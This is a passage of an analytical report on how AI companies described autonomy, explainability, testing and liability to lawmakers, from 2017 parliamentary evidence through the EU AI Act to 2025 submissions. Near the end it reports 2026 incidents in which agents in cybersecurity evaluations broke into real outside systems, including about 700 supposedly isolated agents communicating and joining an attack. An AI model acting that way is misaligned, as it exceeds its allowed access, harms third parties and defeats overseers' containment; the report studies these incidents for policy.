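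The chairman then asked whether the suppliers expected their customers to follow their ethical principles. De Rozairo said "absolutely", but added that SAP could encourage and educate its customers, not mandate what they did with its systems, and that it did not make the principles a contractual requirement. By this account, SAP could promise that a tool was suitable for assisting people, but not that a person would make the decision.

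People with the final say don't always use it. They may rely too much on an automated aid, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, they mostly followed it, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

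People can also trust a system too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. So a human reviewer may trust a system too much or too little, depending partly on which of its mistakes they have seen. A recruiter with 300 CVs to get through in an afternoon is probably more inclined to accept a system's suggestions than the students in the flight simulator, who had little else to do.

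The German company SCHUFA supplies credit scores to banks, which then grant or refuse loans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. This means a decision can count as automated even if a person gives the final approval.

### Was existing law enough?

Firms that testified to the Lords disagreed about liability. Mark Taylor of Dyson did not expect any of its products to fall outside existing legislation, since anything Dyson sells must comply with the rules of its market. Joseph Reger, a chief technology officer at Fujitsu, thought that liability, responsibility and accountability needed "a new definition very soon", because the products were already on sale. Paul Clarke of Ocado listed the parties who might be accountable, from the data provider to the company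 operating the system, and expected the courts to take a long time to decide who was. Arm asked what would happen when "a genuine AI machine" made a harmful decision.

Fujitsu and Arm were also among the companies that the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited as expecting AI to augment workers. A company could evidently believe that AI would mostly help workers without believing that the law was adequate.

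The lawyers also disagreed. Negligence law, broadly, makes people pay for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. The law firm Kemp Little argued that AI fundamentally challenges this principle because it is hard to tell how a system reached its decision. Chris Reed, a law professor, replied that someone is always using the algorithm, and the law can hold that person responsible. But he conceded that the answers might have to come from designers abroad, which would make a case "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". A victim might therefore be unable to afford to prove that someone is liable. The committee could not tell whether existing law was sufficient and asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to look into it.

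In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for robots, under which "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might in the long run become electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause, according to Parltrack. VDMA, a German association that represents major robot makers, had objected to the draft in 2016 as premature and bureaucratic, according to a press article, *Eu proposal robots electronic persons liability*. VDMA made this comment to journalists, not in a consultation reply. The objection was not obviously an attempt to escape liability, since electronic personhood might have shifted some responsibility from makers to their robots.

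By 2022, industry could defend existing law without claiming that AI only assists people. In January of that year, BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, told the Commission in *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* that the 1985 Product Liability Directive was "future-proof, technology-neutral and flexible". Under that directive, producers were liable for damage from defective products even if they had not been careless, whether or not a person had approved the product's output. A leading figure in the robot industry argued similarly in Drives & Controls that the existing machinery directive was "sufficient" and that the EU should concentrate on making sure that products complied with it.

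The directive was weak in what it covered and what victims had to prove. BusinessEurope wanted it to remain based on physical products, with compensation limited to physical and property damage. An applicant wrongly screened out by a recruitment tool would have got nothing. Injured people also had to prove the defect and its link to the damage. BusinessEurope cited a study which accepted that this could be a problem for technically complex products, but noted that the parties settle most cases amicably. Settled cases do not include people who never brought a claim because they could not see how the product worked. In 2024 the EU replaced the directive with one that treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

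### How autonomy entered the AI Act's definition

The draft AI Act of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that used machine learning, logic-based methods or statistical methods to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people had set. The software did not have to be autonomous, so a fairly simple statistical model could qualify. The European AI Forum called this definition too broad.

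The word "autonomy" was already in the draft, but only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. According to the recital, AI systems could operate with "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. In late 2022 the member states proposed defining an AI system as one that operates "with elements of autonomy". The Parliament chose the OECD's phrase for its version of June 2023, and the final Act of 2024 uses it too. The Act's definition covers a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs.

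Companies that wanted a narrower definition got part of what they asked for. The list of techniques is gone, and the requirement that a system infer excludes ordinary software that only follows rules its programmers wrote. The autonomy requirement narrows the definition very little, because a recital explains it as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. A spam filter that has learned from examples meets that requirement. So does a credit-scoring model, even at a bank where a loan officer signs every decision, so a firm can't avoid the definition by saying that its product only assists people.

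Whether a system only assists people matters more in deciding if it is high-risk, the category with the main duties. The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they don't materially influence a decision's outcome, for example because they only do a preparatory task. A supplier therefore has a legal reason to describe its tool as preparatory. But the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, so a tool that ranks job applicants by predicting how they will perform would generally stay high-risk however its supplier described it.

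The definition doesn't single out systems that pursue goals over many steps, so it covers both a model that answers one question and an agent that works overnight. Commercial agents were still crude when lawmakers finished the text.

### Agents in the replies of 2025

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic described the product it was selling as a co-pilot and the one it was forecasting in terms normally used for an employee.

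The same Anthropic submission promised both long autonomous work and a system that asks for clarification like a good employee. These are compatible, but asking is a weak kind of oversight because the system chooses when to do it, and it won't ask if it has misunderstood the task without realising. Requiring approval doesn't depend on the system noticing a problem. An employer can let an agent draft a payment but block it from sending the money until somebody confirms. Human employees work under both arrangements, but Anthropic's comparison mentioned only that they ask questions when unsure, and not that they lack the authority to sign certain contracts however sure they are.

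OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a high degree of autonomy, but the company used modest wording when it proposed a use for AI in government. In a letter of 27 October to the White House science office, mostly about electricity and jobs, Lehane (2025) suggested that agencies launch "AI-assisted permitting and environmental reviews". A permit has legal force, so it matters what the official would still do. "AI-assisted" could describe an official who reads the whole application with a summary to hand, one who checks only the cases the software flags, or one who signs whatever it recommends. The word "augmenting" similarly fitted SAP's shortlist eight years earlier.

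In its second request that year, the White House questioned rules that require human supervision, which gave companies a chance to defend unsupervised systems. Lehane instead asked for faster permits and more power stations.

### Measuring unaided work

Since 2025 there have been fairly good measurements of how much AI agents can do without help. The best-known is the time horizon, published by METR, an independent evaluator. foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that researchers first record how long human experts take to complete each task in a set. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

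The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model of early 2026, at about 14.5 hours for 50% success but only about 1 hour and 3 minutes for 80%. Those two points give a b of about 0.53, so the model would have completed roughly two in three of the tasks that take an expert four hours. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who needs reliable work without supervision.

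A horizon of 14.5 hours refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model ran. The model may finish the task much sooner, or fail at it quickly.

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes when it came out in March 2023, the month the British white paper consultation opened. "Assistant" then fairly described what such models could do in software work. By March 2025, when the three laboratories wrote to the White House, the best horizon was about an hour, so Anthropic's "days, or even weeks" was well beyond anything METR had measured. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies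 a slightly slower doubling, about every 4.2 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

METR had to change the tasks because the models were becoming too capable for them. The tasks used in the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. A more basic limit is that the tasks are largely software engineering. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Code is unusually easy to check, which helps an agent notice and correct its mistakes, but much office work doesn't provide that feedback.

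*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rated the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) later reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

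This rise of more than sixteenfold makes "AI only assists" a poor description of what the best systems can do. But the best model's work still fell short of the professional's on nearly three in five projects, and a client would have to check the work to know which ones. That gives many buyers a practical reason to keep a person reviewing it.

Both measurements test whether a system can pursue a goal to the end without instructions at each step, but not whether anyone lets its decisions take effect without approval. Spam filters have sorted email without human approval for more than twenty years, yet they would score zero on both.

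## Controllability: explaining, testing, overseeing and stopping AI systems

Controllability is how far people can understand, test, oversee, correct and stop a system. It differs from autonomy: the owner of a spam filter lets it act alone but can switch it off at any moment. A company that tells a government its AI is under control may mean any of five things:

- explaining an output, which means giving the real reasons why the system produced that result;
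- testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the results, with or without knowing how it works inside;
- human oversight, which means that a person can watch the system at work and intervene;
- correcting or stopping the system, which means changing its behaviour or switching it off;
- preventing misuse, which means keeping people from doing harm with the system and keeping thieves from copying it.

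A company can truthfully say that it can do one of these things but not another. In 2015, users discovered that Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence noted that, nearly three years later, Google had still not fixed the image recognition and had instead disabled searches for gorillas. Google could stop the offensive output but not correct the underlying fault. Conversely, a company can easily explain a small decision tree, a model that works like a flow chart, but can't recall it after putting it online for anyone to download.

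In 2017 the companies mostly argued that users did not need full explanations of AI systems. By 2023 one leading laboratory was writing that developers could not provide such explanations. Throughout the period, the industry proposed testing systems instead.

### The appliance argument

Google's written evidence to the Commons committee in October 2017 addressed the worry that algorithms are "black boxes", systems whose workings an observer can't see. The Register quoted its reply, which was that "microwaves, automobiles, and lights" are black boxes to their users too, and that people largely trust them anyway. Written out in full, the argument needs five steps:

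1. Most people can't explain how a microwave works.
2. They trust it and use it.
3. They are right to trust it.
4. An algorithm resembles a microwave in whatever makes that trust reasonable.
5. So people can reasonably trust an algorithm that they can't explain.

Google stated the first two steps but not the next two. It concluded that greater transparency "is not the only way" to earn trust, which is a more modest claim than the fifth step.

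The first three steps are plainly true, but the third is true only because of people other than the user. A microwave user's ignorance does no harm because the maker understands the oven. Its designers work to a specification that requires, among other things, that the power cut out when the door opens. An engineer can trace the switch that does this, a laboratory can test it, and the law bars the sale of ovens that fail.

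The fourth step is doubtful for machine learning. Engineers choose the data, the goal and the general design, but training sets the millions of numbers that determine what the system does, and nobody specifies in advance how it should treat each input. If a microwave runs with its door open, an engineer can compare it with the specification and find the broken part. But a recruitment model that turns down women may have no broken part, because it has accurately learned a pattern from past hiring.

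Google's comparison is partly defensible because it used "algorithm" broadly, to cover cooking recipes and walking directions as well as learned systems. The comparison holds fairly well for software that people write line by line. People also trust some things that nobody built to a specification. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Medicine is arguably the better comparison for a learned system, because people can trust a drug based on trials even when nobody understands its mechanism. But regulators require trials before a new drug goes on sale, and the drug doesn't change afterwards, whereas a company may update its model every few weeks.

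Some witnesses to the Lords compared AI with people, whose decisions can also seem illogical or impenetrable, and thought it unrealistic to hold machines to a higher standard. That is a fair point about explanations, but a bank can question a loan officer and discipline one who gives bad reasons.

Taking the appliance comparison seriously would have meant regulating AI with safety standards before sale and recalls afterwards, which Google did not ask for. Martin Wattenberg, a Google researcher, told MPs that many laws already applied and that regulation made more sense sector by sector, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017).

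### Gaming an algorithm that nobody understands

Google's other argument against disclosure was that people would exploit what they learned. Wattenberg gave the example of PageRank, the algorithm that launched the company. PageRank treats a web page as authoritative if other authoritative pages link to it. The founders, who were academics, published the idea. Although the algorithm was patented, spammers then built networks of fake sites that linked to one another.

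Martin Whitfield, an MP on the committee, noticed a tension between several witnesses' warnings that anyone who knew an algorithm's code could game it and others' claims that the systems were too complex for any single person to understand. Wattenberg replied that different algorithms have different properties. Both claims can also be true of the same algorithm. A spammer needs to know only one thing that raises a page's rank, such as incoming links, while a full explanation has to account for everything that affects the rank.

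The gaming argument is much weaker against confidential inspection, because spammers can't exploit what only a regulator has read. In 2017 Google maintained that opening up an algorithm even in a controlled setting increased the risk of gaming. By March 2021, when it replied to Britain's competition authority, it had softened this position. Google's *Algorithms* (2021) suggested that agencies let firms explain to them how particular algorithms work, starting from a "presumption of innocence". Google still opposed publishing its ranking signals, though it accepted that website owners benefit from knowing the main factors in a ranking.

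### What companies meant by interpretable

Nvidia, whose chips are used to train most large models, went further than Google in reassuring Parliament. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence paraphrased the company as saying that machine-learning algorithms are often much shorter and simpler than conventional software, and so in some respects easier to understand and inspect. The committee placed Nvidia in a small minority that saw little need for more intelligible systems.

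The claim about length is true, but an inspector can learn very little from the length of the code. The code that OpenAI released for its language model GPT-2 in 2019 defines the model in fewer than 200 lines, but the behaviour of the largest version also depends on about 1.5 billion learned numbers. A programmer who read all the code would still not know how the model would answer a question.

Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia was more cautious, telling the peers in oral evidence that AI, like other systems in daily use, was "at a level of complexity that cannot be grasped as a whole". He proposed breaking it into pieces, testing whether it did what people expected, and acting if it didn't. Engineers do this with ordinary software, where people design each piece for a known job. They can also do it with the parts around a neural network, such as a filter on its outputs. The network itself is harder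 to break up this way, because training does not assign a known job to each of its numbers.

Google, IBM and Microsoft told the Lords that they were committed to developing interpretable machine learning. Google mentioned a framework called Glassbox, and Microsoft mentioned best practices for intelligible systems. The companies were describing research under way, which implied that the problem was still open. Neither Google nor Microsoft was claiming that it could already explain its most complex models.

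At the Commons hearing, Wattenberg gave the fullest account of what an explanation might contain. He picked up a glass of water and asked what would explain the action. The state of every neuron in his brain would be a complete but useless explanation, while "I plan to take a drink" would be enough. For learned systems, he proposed "algorithmic translucency", which he compared to frosted glass that lets in light but hides details. However, a loan model may have nothing that corresponds to the intention a person can usually report.

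Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft wanted explanations to cover how developers had trained, tested and validated an algorithm and how they would maintain it. This documentation is useful, but it doesn't explain why a system refused a particular loan. For that, she suggested reporting which factors went into a recommendation and how certain the recommendation was. She also suggested building a second, more understandable algorithm that approximates the results of an opaque one. If the second algorithm matched the original on 95% of loan applications, then for the other 5% it would explain decisions the original did not make. Even where the two agree, they may reach the same decision in different ways.

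Nguyen, Microsoft's witness, also said that it takes many data scientists to understand exactly what is going on in an algorithm, and added, "Even then, it is impossible". The published UK Parliament report quotes the remark about data scientists but omits the sentence that follows. Anyone who relied on the report would have thought Microsoft believed that enough data scientists could understand an algorithm.

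The Lords committee considered it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Researchers at Edinburgh had proposed that regulators instead license critical systems that passed standardised tests, regardless of how they worked internally. The industry's later proposals were much closer to the Edinburgh one.

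### Testing as the substitute

Google suggested to MPs in 2017 that auditors could feed an algorithm different inputs and look for unfair results. The Centre for Intelligent Sensing, a university research group, described a method in which auditors invent customers who resemble the real population, then vary their details one at a time. If a lender's model accepts an imaginary applicant and rejects an otherwise identical one of a different sex, the auditor has found discrimination without having to examine how the model works. But the test doesn't show what caused the discrimination, and it would miss a model that discriminates through a detail that stands in for sex, such as a career break.

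Test results also go out of date when people's behaviour changes. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, and at first its estimates closely matched official American data. According to the UK Parliament report, press coverage later prompted healthy people to search for flu, and the estimates went wrong. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications told MPs that such algorithms needed fresh data and full revalidation.

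techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, cautioned that smaller firms might see ethics boards as a burden, but the committee also cited its submission for the view that audits are key to building trust.

In 2021 Google told the competition authority that it had run more than 464,000 experiments on its search engine in 2019, which led to over 3,620 improvements, or fewer than one per hundred experiments. Engineers first tested a change in isolation. Outside raters then compared pages with and without the change, not knowing which was which. If it passed, Google tried it on a small share of real users, usually starting with 0.1%. Google argued that regulators should take the results of such testing as their starting point.

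This is impressive evidence that Google could measure and correct its product. But the tests mainly measured whether users found the results helpful, while the authority was asking whether algorithms harmed consumers and competition. A change might please searchers while moving a rival's website far down the results, and the raters would have no reason to notice. In 2017 Google had described tests that auditors could perform, but in 2021 it proposed starting with its own tests.

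### The written admission of 2023

NTIA (2023) asked which measures would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems were legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. In reply, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) described certification, audits and assessments as ways to help organisations improve an algorithm's explainability. This blurs the distinction between testing a system and explaining it. An audit may show that a model rejects too many people from one district even though nobody, including the auditor, can explain why.

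Anthropic's researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn the numbers inside a neural network into steps that people can follow. The company wrote in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) that "the challenge remains unsolved", that developers could not currently comply with a law requiring interpretable models, and that nobody yet knew how to measure interpretability. This is the clearest written admission by a major developer in the main consultations, although Lanfear and Nguyen had conceded much the same aloud in 2017. Anthropic also warned governments against "explanations" that offered no real insight into a model.

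The admission supported Anthropic's argument against a mandate. But Anthropic asked for other duties in the same document, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to avoid regulation. It wanted the government to require outside red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults) before advanced models were released, once enough qualified testers existed. It also wanted developers to register large training runs with their government in advance, suggesting a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to halt deployment if a model crossed a risk threshold without adequate safeguards.

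Anthropic was almost as frank about testing as about explanation. It called existing evaluations "an incomplete patchwork". One test for social bias took seven doctoral students and a professor the equivalent of two and a half years of one person's work to build. Red teamers might also fail to find a dangerous behaviour that was there. Simple statistics show how much a clean result can leave open. Suppose testers try n prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and see no failures. The highest failure rate p that would still give them a 5% chance of such a clean run satisfies

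(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A system that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could have a true failure rate of about one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day might fail 1,000 times daily. The test result is even less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose prompts at random.

Anthropic wrote that outside auditors testing highly capable models needed more access than ordinary customers have. Auditors had to be able to retrain a model themselves, because extra training can bring out abilities that it doesn't otherwise show. Giving them the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would make this easy but increase the risk of theft. Anthropic was therefore building a connection that would let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, retrain the model without obtaining the weights.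 The company acknowledged that auditors would still rely heavily on the laboratories' own staff, which created conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted the same month, covers red teaming, automated tests and "system cards", which report on a system's risks and safeguards. OpenAI had published two of these cards by then. The comment also says that, to limit misuse, OpenAI trained its models to refuse some requests, searched for abuse with software and human reviewers, and suspended or banned offenders. Monitoring and bans work only while the model runs on computers that the company controls. OpenAI supported licences for the most capable future models and considered it an open question how to choose outside assessors and what standards they should apply. It did not discuss whether anyone could explain what happens inside a model.

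### Government testing in 2025

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic argued for a central government role in testing AI models. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to give officials secure computers, and to hire people who understood both AI and national security. As evidence, it reported that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in internal tests, and exercises with the institute and its British counterpart supported the finding. The company also reported that R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, answered most questions about biological weapons even when the malicious purpose was clear.

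Anthropic could add safeguards to Claude or withdraw it, but DeepSeek could not recall the copies of R1 that people had downloaded. A government can learn about the danger of such a model by testing it, but testing provides no way to switch the model off.

Anthropic, which had called for mandatory outside red teaming in 2023, now used softer wording on compulsory testing. It wrote that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. It also asked for a study of the security measures that might be needed to ensure "sufficient control" over highly agentic models (those that act with little supervision), presumably because it didn't think the answer was already known.

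### Promises and records

In July 2023, between the NTIA replies and the 2025 submissions, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Nine more signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked these commitments by dividing them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searching for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

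The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, and some of the signatories largely don't develop models. A high score shows that a company documented a practice such as red teaming, but not that the red team was effective or that the company would have done less without the commitment.

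Companies also began to publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a company will put in place before it goes further with a model that has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, three months after it had proposed risk thresholds to NTIA. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues judged twelve of these documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, though the standard is demanding for a young industry. One gap was that the frameworks generally did not specify the level of capability at which a company would pause development.

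The evaluations that would trigger such safeguards were not yet dependable either. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a statement of its safety policies for the British government, Anthropic again stressed how difficult it was to build reliable evaluations.

In 2026 the testing itself caused harm. That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration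 error had connected them to the internet.

Testing a faulty microwave puts nobody outside the laboratory at risk, but testers have to contain an agent that can act over a network as well as observe it. The configuration error was an ordinary human mistake that better procedures might have prevented. But Anthropic also faulted the models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judging that they had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

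## Whether risk lies in the use or in the model

A law that requires AI to be tested and overseen must specify who is responsible for doing so. Companies have given governments two kinds of answer. On the use-based view, AI is a general technique and only some applications of it are dangerous, so most duties should fall on the deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use. On the model-based view, some models are dangerous because of what they can do, no matter who has them, so developers should have duties to meet before releasing them.

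In 2020 and 2021, large companies mostly told the EU that risk lies in how AI is used. The view that risk lies in the model itself appeared in the main consultations in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic asked for special rules for the most capable models.

### One tool in two uses

Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021), a summary of its reply on the draft AI Act, gives the clearest example of the use-based view. A restaurant uses a text analysis service to scan customer reviews for praise, which carries little risk. If it used the same service to search CVs for keywords and shortlist job applicants, it might wrongly turn people away. A law that classified the software itself would therefore be too strict on the reviews or too lenient on the CVs.

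Williamson, a consultant giving his own views, made the point more generally in *In Defence of Machines*. He compared AI to steam and electricity and called regulating AI as such a category error. Electricity is an awkward comparison, though, because governments regulate power stations and wiring as well as appliances.

The Commission's 2020 White Paper already based risk partly on use. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* explains that an application would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its intended use were risky. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for the digital industry, wanted the use to count for more than the sector, because any sector contains many different uses. It also asked officials to consider how likely a harm was, as well as how severe. It noted that the same application used for the same purpose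 could carry different risks, depending on how much human oversight there was.

Less persuasively, DIGITALEUROPE wanted to drop "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk because the term could cover anything from economic loss to emotional distress. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by software suffers mostly immaterial damage, and DIGITALEUROPE's own example of a high-risk system was one that affects racial groups differently because its training data were not diverse enough.

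Google agreed that some uses of AI needed extra safeguards. Its *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper* asked for a more nuanced definition of "high-risk" and suggested expanding existing regulatory reviews to cover AI. For high-risk uses outside those reviews, which Google thought were probably rare, it proposed that companies assess themselves with the help of official guidance. Google's full reply, which Rappler quoted, objected that the EU's definition of AI "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope".

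*Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* (Klynge, 2020) summarised Microsoft's reply. Microsoft wanted each duty to go to whoever was best placed to comply with it. It said developers should be open about the limitations and risks of their systems, and that the law should compel them if they weren't, at least for high-risk uses. BSA (2020), which represents software companies, similarly recommended allocating risk to the developer or the deployer, whichever was more appropriate. The Commission had proposed much the same principle, so the disagreement was over who was best placed to comply.

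### Tools without an intended purpose

The draft AI Act put most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions and marketing. This test works for software for reading X-rays, but not for a tool sold for no particular use.

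IBM (2021) said it had long wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses, "not the AI technology itself". It proposed excluding general-purpose "building block" tools from the definition of an AI system, and gave the example of Watson Studio, a workspace in which customers build models. Under this proposal, a customer that trained a tool for a high-risk use would become the provider and take on the duties. Suppliers of software tools, pre-trained models and data would not count as providers.

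For Watson Studio this is reasonable, because the customer chooses the purpose and trains the system with its own data. But IBM wanted the same exemption for pre-trained models, and a company that buys one usually knows much less about it than the seller does. IBM's redraft of the definition limited AI to software whose outputs its developer can't fully predict, and a customer who had no part in the training is unlikely to predict them any better.

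Other associations agreed with IBM. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) wrote that a user who develops a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system should have to comply with the rules. A joint industry letter published by ZPP (2021), a Polish employers' association, gave the example of a deepfake detector that its maker offers to anyone and the police then use. The letter said makers of such tools often lack both the knowledge and the means to meet the Act's requirements. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) added that a provider can't foresee every use of its system or the data that customers will use to retrain it. It wanted companies to be free to divide the duties by contract. That would suit a large supplier with standard terms better than a small customer who has to accept them.

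The European AI Forum shared IBM's worry that the definition was too broad, but had less obvious reasons to support the exemption. Several of its member associations mainly represent start-ups, and a start-up that builds a recruitment product on a larger company's model would inherit the duties.

The companies also disputed which uses belonged on the high-risk list. IBM objected to classing all employment software as high-risk and wanted the law to distinguish between uses within human resources. Its position follows from the use-based view, since software that schedules interviews is less dangerous than software that decides who gets one.

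### From "risk depends on use" to "regulate use"

Put together, the replies make an argument with five premises:

1. An AI system harms people only when someone uses it.
2. The same system can be harmless in one use and harmful in another.
3. So its risk depends on the use.
4. The deployer chooses the use, which the developer often can't see.
5. Duties should fall on whoever can see and control the risk.

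The conclusion is that the law should regulate uses and place the duties on deployers.

The first two premises are close to true. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were in use at the time, although the user was OpenAI, which was testing them. The third is true but easy to misread as saying that risk depends only on the use. For a model m, one can write

Risk(m) = Σ P(u) × H(m, u)

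where P(u) is how likely people are to put the model to use u, H(m, u) is the harm to expect if they do, and the sum runs over all uses. Microsoft's restaurant shows that H changes when u changes and m stays the same. H can also change when m changes and u stays the same, which is the model-based view. The fourth and fifth premises hold for some systems and fail for others.

A hiring tool fits the use-based argument well. The employer, not the developer, decides whether to use it, where to set the cut-off and whether anyone reads the rejected applications. Even a crude keyword filter can treat applicants very unfairly, and a rule that covered only highly capable models would miss it.

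But the employer may not be able to tell whether the tool is biased. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and the tool shortlists eight men and five women. With so few applicants, a gap of that size often arises by chance. A supplier that pooled the results of 1,000 such employers would have 20,000 applicants of each sex, and the same gap, 40% against 25%, would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the supplier has those results only if its customers share them, and Microsoft said in its 2021 summary that suppliers frequently can't see how customers deploy their services. If the law places the whole duty on either the employer or the supplier, that party will lack some of the information it needs.

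Microsoft (2024), a supplier, later described much of this complaint from deployers when it listed the risks for customers who use a model through its maker's servers. These customers can't retrain the model unless the maker allows it, and they rely on the maker to keep it running. If they have to report malicious use, they may also need information from the maker. In 2020, the Scottish Government had foreseen related difficulties when a company builds another firm's AI into its product or when the supplier keeps updating the software. After such an update, a bank may be using a different model from the one it tested.

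A chatbot is a harder case because it has so many uses. The same model may plan a menu for one person and advise another on drug doses. When people use it through the developer's own website, the developer is also the deployer, so under both views the duties fall on the same company. If a pharmacy adds the chatbot to its website, the duties fall on different companies depending on the view. The pharmacy knows that customers will ask about medicines and can block those questions or pass them to a pharmacist, but it can't do much about the model's tendency to invent facts. If the developer reduces that tendency, every business that uses the model benefits, whereas businesses adding their own checks would repeat the same work and probably do some of it badly.

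For a model that finds flaws in software, the argument fails at the fourth and fifth premises. A bank can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, and a criminal can use it to break into them. The criminal chooses the use and controls the risk, so the fifth premise would put the duties on the criminal, who already ignores the law against breaking into computers and would ignore these duties too. Before an attack, only the developer or a company hosting the model can do much to limit its misuse, by vetting customers, watching for abuse or delaying release while others repair their software. But a rule that keeps the model from criminals may also keep it from a small bank's security team.

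The case for regulating use is therefore strongest where the deployer is a known organisation with something to lose and officials can define the harm in advance. They can define discrimination in lending, for example, much more precisely than a dangerous level of general ability. The case for regulating models is strongest where users are hostile or unknown and a single misuse could do great damage, because such a use can dominate the total in the formula even if P(u) is tiny.

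### Licences for the most capable models

OpenAI told NTIA in June 2023 that developers had to act responsibly with the most advanced capabilities, whatever domain people used them in. It supported requiring a licence to create a model likely to prove more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt strong security, and companies that rent out computing power might need licences too. OpenAI pointed to aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already require licences.

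The proposal covered only "future generations" of models, so it didn't imply that GPT-4 was too dangerous to sell without a licence. OpenAI considered rules written by sector specialists a critical part of accountability in medicine, education and employment. It also wrote that a system's effects depend partly on its use and context. It was asking for rules based on the model in addition to rules based on its use.

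Microsoft had also called for licensing shortly before. MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee and License AI* reports that the company endorsed a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a new agency. In July, outside any consultation, Microsoft (2023) pledged to support a licensing regime for highly capable models. That October, in response to a British government request for companies' safety policies, Microsoft (2023) described capability thresholds it had set with OpenAI. A frontier model that reached one would trigger a review before its first release.

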